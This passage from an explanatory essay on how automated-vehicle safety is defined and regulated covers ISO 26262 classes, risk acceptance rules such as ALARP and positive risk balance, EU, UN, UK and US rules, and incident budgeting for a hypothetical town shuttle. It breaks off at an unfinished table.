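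Carmakers need a procedure for deciding which errors are safety problems, and ISO 26262 provides one for malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, describes how it works in the first edition. Engineers list possible malfunctions and consider each one in different driving situations. A malfunction in a situation where it could hurt someone is a hazardous event, which the engineers rate on three scales:

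| Scale | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the injury | 0: no injuries | 3: fatal injuries |
| Exposure to the situation | 0: almost never | 4: very frequently |
| Controllability by the driver | 0: controllable in general | 3: difficult or impossible to control |

They then add the three ratings to assign the event a class, called an automotive safety integrity level. A total of 10 means class D, which has the strictest requirements, 9 means class C, 8 means class B and 7 means class A. Events that score 6 or less, or have a zero on any scale, receive no safety class. For these, the standard requires only "quality management", which means ordinary good engineering without special safety measures.

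Suppose the shuttle's door closes on a passenger's hand because the obstruction sensor has failed. As an illustration, the injury is light (1), the door closes at every stop (4), and a driver who is watching the door can easily reopen it (1). The total is 6, so the event falls under quality management. If the town removes the driver and nobody on board can reopen the door, controllability rises to 3 and the total to 8, which puts the same event in class B.

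Schildbach expects controllability to rise to 3 for automated vehicles in general, because the people inside may be unable to take over. Leaving out ratings of zero, fixing controllability at 3 halves the share of rating combinations that fall under quality management, from 18 of 36 to 3 of 12.

Events below the line can still be harmful. A potentially fatal event (3) in an uncommon situation (2) that a driver can easily control (1) also scores 6.

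The class determines how rigorously engineers must work, but it doesn't set an acceptable number of incidents. The standard does set a numerical target for random hardware faults, which in class D is one per 100 million hours. But software errors are not random in this way, so the standard relies on a prescribed development process to prevent them. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) points out that ISO 26262 neither states its criteria for accepting risk nor quantifies how much its measures reduce risk.

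Koopman and Widen add that the standard doesn't explicitly require engineers to calculate the vehicle's total risk. In practice, companies assess hazards one at a time and consider the vehicle safe if none presents an unreasonable risk. But small risks can add up. If a vehicle has 200 unrelated hazards and each causes harm once in a million hours, the vehicle will cause harm about once in 5,000 hours.

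ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough. It distinguishes incomplete specifications, such as one that overlooks pigeons, from technical limitations, such as a camera that can't see a cyclist against low sun. The standard calls the low sun a triggering condition. Engineers look for previously unknown hazardous scenarios and improve the system until the remaining risk is reasonable. Unlike ISO 26262, ISO 21448 requires them to define explicit criteria for that risk.

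Roughly, ISO 26262 deals with behaviour that is incorrect and unsafe, and ISO 21448 deals with behaviour that is correct but unsafe. ISO 26262 leaves much of the behaviour that is incorrect but safe to quality management. This division does not fit trained components perfectly. A network that misses a pedestrian in a grey coat has given a wrong answer, but if it is running exactly as its engineers built it, the problem belongs under ISO 21448.

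Confusing ISO 26262 with ISO 21448 can leave the evidence for safety incomplete. The German regulation requires an automated vehicle at an intersection to stay more than three seconds away from a collision. A manufacturer needs a state-of-the-art safety evaluation to deviate from this, and the regulation accepts compliance with ISO 26262 as sufficient. Nolte and colleagues object that pulling out into too small a gap is not an electronic fault, so it belongs under ISO 21448. A manufacturer could show that its electronics work perfectly without showing that its cars choose safe gaps.

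### Whether safety is part of quality

Safety can still be part of quality, as it is in ISO/IEC 25010:2023, and there are good reasons to include it. A shuttle that injures its passengers is a bad shuttle, just as one that keeps breaking down is. If safety is part of quality, a company can't call a dangerous product high-quality just because it matches its specification, and it has less excuse for leaving safety to a separate department.

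But a property of a product can still need its own measure and evidence. Safety can change while the product stays the same. Leveson gives the example of a gun fired in an empty desert and then in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is safe only in the desert. Similarly, the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that rocket, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, it led to the loss of the launcher on its maiden flight in 1996.

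Reliability also depends on the conditions of use, so this argument is no reason to drop safety from the list of quality characteristics. It does limit what the town can conclude from tests of the shuttle's code. Those tests can't measure how often people step into the road on the town's loop, or how closely local drivers follow a slow vehicle.

### Proposals to widen the definition

Koopman and Widen want a broader definition of safety because existing ones don't cover some of the problems robotaxis have caused. ISO 26262 counts only physical injury as harm. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment, and harm to animals. Neither standard was written mainly to address problems such as blocked fire engines. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, sometimes because a vehicle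 had stopped when it could not handle a situation safely. These incidents took up emergency workers' time and attention, though nobody definitively showed that they had harmed anyone.

Koopman and Widen also describe a driving automation system whose programming let it roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which led to a recall. They imagine a study showing that this reduces rear-end collisions. Many people would still consider the system unacceptable, because its makers had automated a violation of traffic law.

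Koopman and Widen therefore propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, supported by a documented argument and evidence. One of these constraints would normally limit total risk. Others could forbid certain behaviour or limit harm to a particular group, since an average might hide that harm. Losses would include negative effects on society, and risk would include patterns of losses as well as single events. They present this definition as the start of a discussion rather than a finished standard.

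Nolte and colleagues agree that physical injury is too narrow a basis, but argue that existing definitions of risk already allow for other kinds of harm. They also think the new term "loss" shifts attention from the harm itself to its effects. They prefer to define harm as a violation of what the people affected value, including physical wellbeing, mobility and legality.

Either approach would cover the blocked fire engine. But a definition that includes mobility could also make the shuttle's late arrival at the hospital a safety problem, and it would then be hard to say which quality problems were not safety problems. The UK Act defines travelling "safely" separately from travelling "legally", where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The town could likewise set separate limits for injuries, traffic offences and blocked emergency vehicles, whether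 or not it calls all of them safety.

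## Rules for deciding how much harm is acceptable

A town that sets separate limits for injuries, traffic offences and blocked fire engines still has to decide how high to set each one. Engineers start from a risk acceptance rule, a general principle such as "no worse than the system it replaces". They use this rule to derive an acceptance criterion, the concrete level of risk that a given system must not exceed.

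Carmakers took most of these rules from other fields. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) traces three of them to EN 50126, a European railway safety standard from the 1990s. ISO 21448 now lists the same three for cars and adds a fourth, positive risk balance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that each rule needs a benchmark, an existing risk to compare the new one with. The rules give different results because they use different benchmarks.

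### As low as reasonably practicable

The British rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) divides them into three bands. Above an upper limit, a risk is unacceptable almost regardless of its benefits. Below a lower limit, nobody has to reduce it further. In between, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This test comes from a 1949 court case about the death of a coal miner.

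*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets the upper limit at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and the lower limit at 1 in a million for both. These are guidelines, not law. EN 50126 gives no definite limits, so Junietz and colleagues use figures from an engineering consultancy. These put the upper limit near the yearly risk of dying on the road (about 1 in 10,000) and the lower limit near the chance of being struck by lightning (about 1 in 10 million, a tenth of the HSE's lower limit).

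Suppose the town's shuttle has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing someone in a given year, and a better sensor would halve it. Over ten years, the sensor would prevent 0.0025 deaths on average. If the town values preventing a death at €2 million, the sensor is worth €5,000. The town should buy it for €4,000 and can refuse it at €500,000. At €20,000, the decision depends on whether a cost of four times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate.

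ALARP's main weakness is that it gives testers no figure to test against between the limits. It also requires putting a price on a life, and its result changes whenever sensors get cheaper. The changing result is also an advantage, because a manufacturer can't stop at a fixed number while an easy improvement is available.

### At least as good as the existing system

The French rule is *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or GAMAB, which means "overall at least as good". A new system must not pose more risk than an equivalent system that people already accept. For a self-driving car on German motorways, the equivalent is people driving on the same motorways. Calculations by Junietz and colleagues imply about 1.5 fatal accidents per billion kilometres on those motorways in 2016.

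"Overall" means a new system can be worse in one respect if it is better in others, so someone has to weight the harms. Junietz and colleagues assume a fatal accident is ten times as bad as one with severe injuries, but note that there is no standard weighting. If a system causes one more fatal accident a year than human drivers but 15 fewer accidents with severe injuries, it passes with a weight of 10 and fails with a weight of 20.

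The choice of existing system to compare against matters just as much. Motorways are among the safest roads, so a motorway pilot compared with driving on all roads could pass even if it were less safe than ordinary motorway driving.

A bigger problem is that new technology may be less safe at first. Junietz and colleagues discuss Airbus data on several generations of airliners. Each new generation started with a higher rate of fatal accidents than the aircraft already in service, but had the lowest rate after five to ten years. If regulators had applied GAMAB strictly on the first day, they would have grounded aircraft that later saved lives. Junietz and colleagues therefore favor introducing automated vehicles under close monitoring and improving them.

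Aviation is a favourable precedent, however, because crews supervise the automation and the industry reports and studies critical situations. Accepting the argument also means that some people bear a higher risk now for the sake of others later, and pedestrians killed in the early years do not benefit from later improvements.

### Minimum endogenous mortality

Children of about ten have the lowest death rate of any age group. The German rule of minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM, takes this rate as its benchmark and allows any one technical system to add a twentieth of it:

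yearly limit per person = lowest yearly death rate ÷ 20

EN 50126 uses death rates from the 1980s, about 2 in 10,000, which give a limit of 1 in 100,000 per person per year. Junietz and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer death rates and got a limit of 2.5 in a million, which is four times stricter.

The rule divides by 20 because people live with several technical systems at once. It is meant to keep the added risk insignificant, but if twenty systems each reached their limit, they would together double a ten-year-old's risk of dying.

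MEM is simple and protects each individual, but its benchmark has little to do with vehicles, and the limit became stricter only because fewer children died. The rule also does not account for what the new system replaces. An automated car that exposed its user to a 3 in 100,000 yearly risk of death would fail, even if it replaced a human-driven car with twice that risk.

### Positive risk balance

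In 2017, a German government ethics commission concluded that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Unlike GAMAB, this rule, known as positive risk balance, doesn't allow a system that is merely as good as human drivers.

For driver assistance, the balance is between the harm a system prevents and the harm it causes. ISO 21448 gives the example of automatic emergency braking, which sometimes brakes needlessly and may cause a rear-end collision. There, needless braking must be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by people. Betschinske and colleagues interpret this as a positive risk balance, but note that the system can't prevent every rear-end collision. If human drivers cause 1,000 such collisions and the system can prevent 400 of them, a limit of 1,000 is too generous, because the balance turns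 negative once the system causes more than 400.

The rule sets no numerical threshold, so any reduction in harm satisfies it, however small. Because it adds up harm across everyone, it also permits a system that saves 100 car occupants but kills 20 additional pedestrians.

Stellet and colleagues proposed the rule "effectively no fleet incidents", which is the only alternative Betschinske and colleagues know of to the rules listed in ISO 21448. If we take the name literally, the highest acceptable incident rate depends on the size of the fleet. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving 500 hours a year for ten years, covers 500 million hours, so its rate would have to be below 2 incidents per billion hours for the expected number of incidents to be less than one. A manufacturer with 100 such cars could have a rate a thousand times higher.

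### The competent and careful driver

British law has long held drivers to the standard of an imaginary competent and careful driver, and people who fall below that standard commit careless driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, applies the same standard to machines. As Nolte and colleagues point out, the regulation accepts that machines can prevent only some of the collisions that a competent human could not prevent.

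This rule is easiest to apply to a single event. If a child runs out from behind a van, investigators can ask whether a careful driver would have stopped in time. The rule is much harder to turn into an accident rate, because nobody keeps separate statistics for careful and competent drivers, and the ordinary statistics include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Regulation 157 also doesn't tie the comparison to the vehicle's operating conditions, which Nolte and colleagues consider a weakness.

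### The rules in one unit

If a driverless car carries one person for 500 hours a year, or about two hours every working day, the yearly limit can be divided by 500 to get an hourly one. The usual MEM limit of 1 death per 100,000 people a year then becomes 20 deaths per billion hours.

For comparison, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024. At an assumed average speed of 30 mph, that rate equals 360 deaths per billion hours of driving. In the table, careful and competent drivers are also assumed, only for illustration, to have half the average rate.

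| Rule | Limit before conversion | Deaths per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP, lower limit | 1 in a million per year | 2 |
| MEM, newer death rates | 2.5 in a million per year | 5 |
| MEM, usual figure | 1 in 100,000 per year | 20 |
| GAMAB, German motorways in 2016 | 1.5 fatal accidents per billion km, at 100 km/h | 150 |
| Competent and careful driver, US roads | Half the average rate (assumed) | 180 |
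| ALARP, upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 per year | 200 |
| GAMAB, US roads in 2024 | 1.2 per 100 million miles, at 30 mph | 360 |
| Positive risk balance, US roads in 2024 | Any improvement on the average | Below 360 |

A self-driving car that killed 100 people per billion hours would have a lower death rate than human drivers on both German motorways and American roads. It would also be below the upper ALARP limit, although its maker would have to keep improving it. But its death rate would be five times the usual MEM limit and 20 times the newer one.

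The rows measure slightly different things. The ALARP and MEM limits apply to one person, whereas the American rate counts everyone who dies, including pedestrians and people in other cars. If we assume half of those deaths are of the vehicle's own occupants, the gap between the human rate and the newer MEM limit falls from a factor of 72 to 36, which is still far too large to claim that the rules agree.

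Yearly limits also make the hourly limit depend on how much someone travels. The usual MEM limit works out to 100 deaths per billion hours for a person who rides 100 hours a year, and 5 for someone who rides 2,000. Flying has the same problem. Junietz and colleagues estimate about one fatal accident per ten million flights, so a passenger who takes 20 flights a year runs ten times the yearly risk of one who takes two on the same aircraft.

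### Different limits for users, passers-by and society

People's tolerance of a risk depends partly on whether they chose it. Junietz and colleagues draw on research, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, which found that people accept a yearly risk of death of up to about 1 in 100 for voluntary activities such as dangerous sports, about 1 in 100,000 at work, and about 1 in a million for risks that others impose on them. They divide the older figures by four because life has become safer since then. These figures describe the risks people have tolerated, which aren't necessarily the risks they should accept.

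From this research and the traditional rules, they derive three limits for automated cars on German motorways. The limit for the user is 2.15 fatal accidents per billion kilometres, however many automated cars there are. It is the rate for human drivers plus the newer MEM allowance, spread over 4,000 km a year. The user may therefore face more risk than in an ordinary car, on the grounds that the user also benefits.

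Passers-by get no such benefit, so their limit starts from imposed risks. It also depends on how common the vehicles are, because an individual driver rarely meets one when there are few of them:

limit for passers-by = 0.0625 fatal accidents per billion km ÷ share of vehicles that are automated

At a share of 3%, the limit for passers-by is about 2.1, close to the user's limit. At smaller shares, the user's limit is stricter. At 10%, the limit for passers-by is about 0.6, less than half the human rate. Junietz and colleagues leave out the benefit to passers-by of replacing worse drivers because they think people will acknowledge it only when the difference in the statistics is undeniable.

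Society as a whole cares about the total. Junietz and colleagues measured how much the fatal accident rate varied around its trend from 2010 to 2016 and found a standard deviation of 0.094 per billion kilometres, or about 23 fatal accidents a year. They would let automated cars raise the overall rate by one standard deviation when they are introduced, but require them to be three standard deviations better than the human trend once they have replaced all other cars:

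limit for society = human rate + 0.094 × ((1 − share) ÷ share − 3)

With a human rate of 1.5, society's limit for automated cars is about 5.8 when their share is 2%, 2.1 at 10%, 1.5 at 25% and 1.2 at 100%. The user's limit is therefore much stricter in the early years. Under society's limit alone, automated cars could be about 40% more dangerous than human drivers at a share of 10%, but would have to be almost 20% safer at 100%.

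The allowance for society rests on a weak argument, because 23 additional fatal accidents are just as serious even though they may be hard to distinguish from an ordinary bad year. Junietz and colleagues acknowledge that a different regression or period would change the standard deviation, so the number of tolerated deaths depends partly on a statistical choice.

### The number in European law

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that work in a predefined area, travel on a fixed route or park themselves, so it would apply to the town's shuttle. Under point 7.1.1 of Annex II, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria but must take into account any existing accident data, data on competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art.

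For the market introduction of automated vehicles, a footnote suggests an "indicative aggregated acceptance criteria" of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which is 100 per billion hours. It cites current EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars as the basis, but does not show the calculation. Manufacturers may use another metric or method if they can demonstrate that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

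If the shuttle ran for 4,000 hours a year, this rate would mean one death every 2,500 years. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, each running the same hours, would kill about 40 people a year. Both would meet the criterion, because it limits the death rate, not the total number of deaths.

The regulation also defines unreasonable risk as a higher level of risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Nolte and colleagues quote the definition as referring to a competently and carefully driven vehicle, but those words appear only in point 7.1.1, as one of the things a manufacturer must consider. A comparison with ordinary driving is easier to pass because it includes drunk and tired drivers. The EU definition is therefore closer to GAMAB than to the competent and careful driver standard.

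The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 but did not change the footnote. It mainly concerns cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h, which must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in their path. This absolute requirement is plausible because a car at parking speed can nearly always stop. The approval authority, not the manufacturer, sets the pass and fail criteria for the parking tests.

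### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two texts on automated driving. One is a UN Regulation, under which countries approve vehicles and recognise each other's approvals. The other, document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139, is a Global Technical Regulation, a common text for countries to adopt into their own law.

The UN Regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of governments object within six months, according to a notice the United Nations (2026) sent them on 30 July. In CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, also expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, but Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*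 (2026) gave approximately one month. The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a separate treaty and takes legal effect only as countries write it into their own rules.

Neither text relies on a single number. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft Global Technical Regulation, contrasts the regulation's approach with a "single, bright-line performance metric". The manufacturer must instead present a safety case, which *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. The paper recommends that the safety case cover both the product and its development process, and that the manufacturer argue separately why its evidence is trustworthy. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical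 Regulation also requires safety management, monitoring in service, and validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads.

Automated driving systems must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on the January draft and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) on the adopted rules. The drafters were still discussing what this meant weeks before the vote. One proposal for the accompanying guidance, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, was that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply that level of safety, allowing for national differences. A later proposal treats the driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers in different countries could therefore base their hypothetical drivers on different data.

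### National rules

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without the vehicles. The Act thus combines the imaginary driver with a positive risk balance, and a vehicle could pass one test and fail the other. For example, a vehicle that drives as well as a careful human might not improve road safety if it draws passengers away from trains, which are much safer.

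The principles will determine how strict this is. In 2025, the government was still collecting evidence on what they should contain and planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

German law also combines two rules, perhaps unintentionally. The clause that accepts the general risk of local traffic is roughly GAMAB, but an annex to the same regulation requires test cases that can show the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones, which is a positive risk balance. Nolte and colleagues call the two contradictory. A vehicle that is safer than human-driven ones could satisfy both, so the conflict mainly matters for a vehicle that is only as safe.

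China supported the UN rules. In January 2026, its representative told the UN working party that China's national regulation builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* asked the public about the draft Global Technical Regulation, including how the US position on it could relate to future domestic rules. A July 2026 US plan proposes tests of behavioural competency, meaning the ability to handle particular driving tasks.

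### Tests of behaviour and limits on outcomes

The quality provisions in these laws require specific behaviour in a given situation, so a tester can check them like any other specification. The safety provisions limit how much harm may occur while a system is in service.

| Law | Required behaviour | Limits on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Avoid pedestrians and cyclists in defined situations; brake in time for vehicles that cut in | No more risk than comparable manual driving; 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as an indication |
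| UN, 2026 | Perform the whole driving task safely, as shown in simulation, on tracks and on roads | No unreasonable risk; at least as safe as a competent and careful driver |
| UK | Travel with an acceptably low risk of traffic infractions | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers; better road safety overall |
| Germany | Stay more than three seconds away from a collision at intersections | No significant danger beyond local traffic; safer than human-driven vehicles |

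The planned American competency tests would belong in the column on behaviour. The British requirement on infractions could go in either column, because it sets an acceptable frequency for incorrect behaviour.

Rules on vehicle behaviour can be very precise. Under the European Commission's regulation, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h in town or on a rural road must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist who does so at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person from view, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact.

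For vehicles that cut in, the regulation specifies how much warning makes a collision avoidable. Its figures follow from this calculation:

minimum warning time = closing speed ÷ (2 × deceleration) + reaction time + half the time the brakes take to build up

If the closing speed is 20 km/h and the passengers wear seat belts, the regulation assumes braking at 6 m/s², a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a build-up time of 0.3 seconds. If it has more than 0.71 seconds' warning, the vehicle must avoid the collision. If passengers are standing or unbelted, the assumed braking falls to 2.4 m/s² and the warning time rises to 1.32 seconds. So if a van cuts in with one second's warning, a car with belted passengers must avoid it, but a shuttle with standing passengers doesn't have to.

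For pedestrians and cyclists, the assumed deceleration is 6 m/s² even when passengers are standing. These figures reflect a judgement about whose safety comes first, since standing passengers are protected from hard braking when the alternative is hitting a van, but not when it is hitting a pedestrian.

The behaviour tests also require automated vehicles to outperform humans in one respect, reaction time. When an automated vehicle turns in front of other drivers, the regulation allows those drivers 1.5 seconds to react, but it allows the automated vehicle only 0.1 seconds. The general limit on outcomes requires automated vehicles only to match manual driving.

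Passing all these tests would not show that a shuttle kills fewer than one person per ten million hours, because the tests cover only a few situations. The EU regulation therefore requires both kinds of evidence.

### Who decides, and why laws use words

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer proposes the acceptance criterion, and the approval authority examines the documents, audits the company's safety management and carries out spot checks. If the authority is satisfied, the law treats the remaining risk as acceptable for entry into service, but the manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety throughout its life. In Britain, a minister decides on the principles, and pedestrians have no direct vote under either procedure.

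Lawmakers have practical reasons to avoid setting a numerical limit on harm. Junietz and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove a vehicle meets any of their limits before it enters service, so no applicant could show that it had met a binding one. A single limit would also have to suit a parking garage, a motorway and a market square, and lawmakers would have to revise it as human driving became safer.

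There is also a political reason to avoid a numerical threshold. Under Vision Zero, the EU's stated road safety goal is that nobody should die in traffic, which makes it awkward to publish a permitted death rate. Junietz and colleagues warn that the public may still reject a scientifically defensible level of risk, especially if a fatal accident happens in the first days of service. "Competent and careful" sounds better than "100 deaths per billion hours", even if the two mean much the same. Courts are also used to applying such words to individual cases.

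But a limit stated in words still requires someone to choose a number. The manufacturer then makes that choice in its safety case, which the public may never see. Two companies could choose rules whose limits differ by a factor of 18 (the usual MEM figure and the American human rate in the table of converted limits) and each call its result reasonable. An indicative figure like the one in the EU footnote at least gives an approval authority something to compare a proposal with, and a company that prefers another method has to justify it.

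## Setting a limit for each kind of incident

An overall limit such as 100 deaths per billion hours is hard to use while a vehicle is in development. Test fleets drive too little to record many deaths, and a limit on deaths doesn't cover broken wrists, dented bumpers or blocked fire engines. Engineers therefore break the overall limit down into limits for particular kinds of incident, but they first have to decide what counts as an incident.

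### What to count

Deaths are the easiest incidents to count, because people rarely disagree about whether one has happened. They are also the least useful in testing, because they are so rare. On American roads there is about one death for every 83 million miles (134 million km) of driving. Ten shuttles that each covered 40,000 km a year would need about 335 years to drive that far.

Injuries are more frequent than deaths, but someone has to grade their severity, which may not be clear at first. A passenger who walks away from a fall may learn the next day that her wrist is broken. A simpler option is to record whether anyone went to hospital. This is easy to observe but matches severity only roughly, since paramedics may take in someone with a bruise as a precaution, and someone with a broken finger may go home. Whoever keeps the count must also decide whether to count events or injured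 people, because a crash that injures three passengers could count as one or three.

Near misses are more frequent still, and their number depends almost entirely on how they are defined. If the town first counts every time the shuttle passes within 1 metre of a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h, and then changes the distance to 1.5 metres, the total will rise even though the shuttle drives as before. If the shuttle's own sensors record the near misses, the log will leave out pedestrians the sensors never detected, and those cases matter most.

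Some incidents involve no contact with the vehicle. Suppose the shuttle pulls out in front of a van, and the van swerves into a lamp post. The shuttle is undamaged and may have recorded an uneventful trip.

### Hours, kilometres or trips

Dividing an incident count by the amount of driving gives a rate, and the unit used to measure driving can change which of two vehicles has the lower rate. In this invented example, the shuttle and a robotaxi each run for 4,000 hours a year, but the robotaxi drives faster and makes longer trips.

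| | Shuttle | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in a year | 40,000 km | 120,000 km |
| Trips in a year | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| Incidents in a year | 2 | 3 |
| Incidents per 1,000 hours | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Incidents per 100,000 km | 5 | 2.5 |
| Incidents per 10,000 trips | 1 | 2.5 |

The shuttle has the lower rate per hour and per trip, but twice the robotaxi's rate per kilometre. (With so few incidents, either result could be luck.)

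An incident limit can be set per trip, per distance or per hour. Passengers care about the risk per trip, while national road statistics usually give rates per mile or kilometre. An hourly limit suits equipment that can fail while the vehicle is standing still. But an hourly limit is easier for slow vehicles to meet, and a manufacturer could halve its rate by leaving the system switched on while a shuttle waits at a station. A limit per kilometre is easier to meet for vehicles that cover long distances on motorways, where there are few pedestrians. Whoever sets a limit should therefore fix the unit in advance, including whether waiting time and empty trips count.

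### What US companies must report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The current rules are in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA responded to public comments, left the order unchanged and said it planned to turn it into a permanent regulation. At that time, the order applied to 106 companies.

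A crash, under the order, is a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes damage, injury or death, or allegedly does so. A vehicle is also involved if its driving contributed to someone else's impact, so the van and the lamp post would count. The automation must have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end. For vehicles that drive themselves, the deadline depends on the outcome:

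| Deadline | Crashes covered |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of it | Someone died or went to hospital; a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person; an airbag opened; a truck towed a vehicle away |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with probable damage above $1,000; crashes with less damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

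Only the five-day rule applies to driver-assistance systems that steer and brake under a human's supervision, and a tow-away alone does not trigger it for these systems.

The shuttle's imaginary log for one month contained no injuries, one scraped bollard, six near misses and forty hard stops. If the town were in the United States, the company would have to report only the scraped bollard, however cheap the repair. If a parking car had instead scratched the stationary shuttle and done $600 of damage, the company would have nothing to report. NHTSA introduced the damage rule to filter out many collisions in which another vehicle hits a stationary one, because reports of minor bumps had rarely helped its investigations.

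The definition of a crash also seems to exclude passengers' falls when the shuttle brakes for pigeons. The shuttle hits no road user or property, so even a broken hip might not have to be reported.

Some commenters wanted NHTSA to collect data on near misses and mileage as well. NHTSA refused, saying that both would add to the reporting burden and change the order's focus. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects and says it is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. The agency can ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company.

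This is a sensible design for finding defects, but it means the reports alone can't show whether a company is below an incident threshold. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on vehicles that drive themselves, 2,810 of them under the five-day rule, but these figures don't show whether the vehicles crash often or just drive a lot. Comparing years is also risky, because the 2025 amendment changed which crashes count. In earlier reports, some companies confused automated driving with driver assistance, and NHTSA says it is working with them to correct the data.

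Crash reports also miss some of the behaviour that has recently worried the agency most. In *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, Stillman describes Waymo robotaxis that repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses and drove through construction zones at speed. The agency has also called on companies to keep their cars out of the way of emergency crews. The order doesn't require a report when a car passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone, because the car hasn't crashed. NHTSA can still act on such events through recalls. It also intends to identify metrics that predict and track safety outcomes, according to an entry in the government's list of planned rules, published by OMB, the White House budget office.

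### The Quantitative Risk Norm

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that a town could use to limit injuries, dents and near misses together. The researchers, from a Swedish research institute and companies that develop automated vehicles, wanted to replace the hazard analysis in ISO 26262, in which engineers rate each malfunction in each driving situation.

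That analysis suits a human-driven car better than an automated one. Suppose a fault limits a car's braking to 4 m/s². A human driver who expects full braking may hit someone, so engineers estimate how often drivers need to brake harder than 4 m/s². An automated car that detects the fault can slow down and keep a greater distance. If it is also programmed to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² for the passengers' comfort, it will very rarely need more than 4 m/s². How often the car gets into a dangerous situation therefore depends on the design that the engineers are trying to rate. The number of possible situations is also practically endless, so the engineers could never show that they had rated them all.

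Warg and colleagues start from the outcomes instead. Engineers divide consequences into classes and give each class a maximum frequency, which is lower for more severe consequences. Together, these limits form the risk norm. The paper's example has six classes, three for injuries and three for "quality", but the number is not fixed. Warg and colleagues also do not specify how strict the norm should be, which depends on the risk acceptance rules.

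"Quality" here means the absence of unwanted traffic events that injure nobody, such as a dented bumper or a cyclist having to brake hard. This is an unusual meaning, because it does not require the design, code and behaviour to be correct. A shuttle that follows its specification perfectly may still cause a quality incident by frightening a cyclist. Putting such events on the same scale as injuries is useful because one list then covers everything from a scare to a death, with higher permitted frequencies for less harmful events.

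The next step is to sort all possible incidents into types, so that each incident belongs to exactly one. Most types combine what the vehicle meets with how fast or how close the encounter is. For pedestrians and other unprotected people, the paper gives three examples:

- the vehicle comes within 1 metre at more than 10 km/h but doesn't hit the person
- it hits the person at less than 10 km/h
- it hits the person at between 10 and 70 km/h

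A useful incident type has fairly predictable consequences, and engineers can design for it. Separating collisions at 17 km/h from those at 19 km/h would be unnecessary because the injuries hardly differ. Pedestrians with haemophilia would suffer worse injuries than others, but a separate type for them would be useless because no camera can recognise them.

Engineers then estimate what share of each type leads to each consequence. For every class, the contributions of all types must add up to less than the limit:

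sum over all incident types of (frequency of the type × share with this consequence) < limit for this consequence

Finally, the permitted frequency of each incident type becomes a safety requirement. For example, collisions with pedestrians at under 10 km/h must occur fewer than a stated number of times per million hours.

### A budget with invented numbers

Suppose the town allows 1 severe injury and 10 light ones per million hours, and its engineers expect the following collisions with pedestrians. For simplicity, none are fatal and each injures at most one person.

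| Incident type | Per million hours | Severe injuries | Light injuries | Nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
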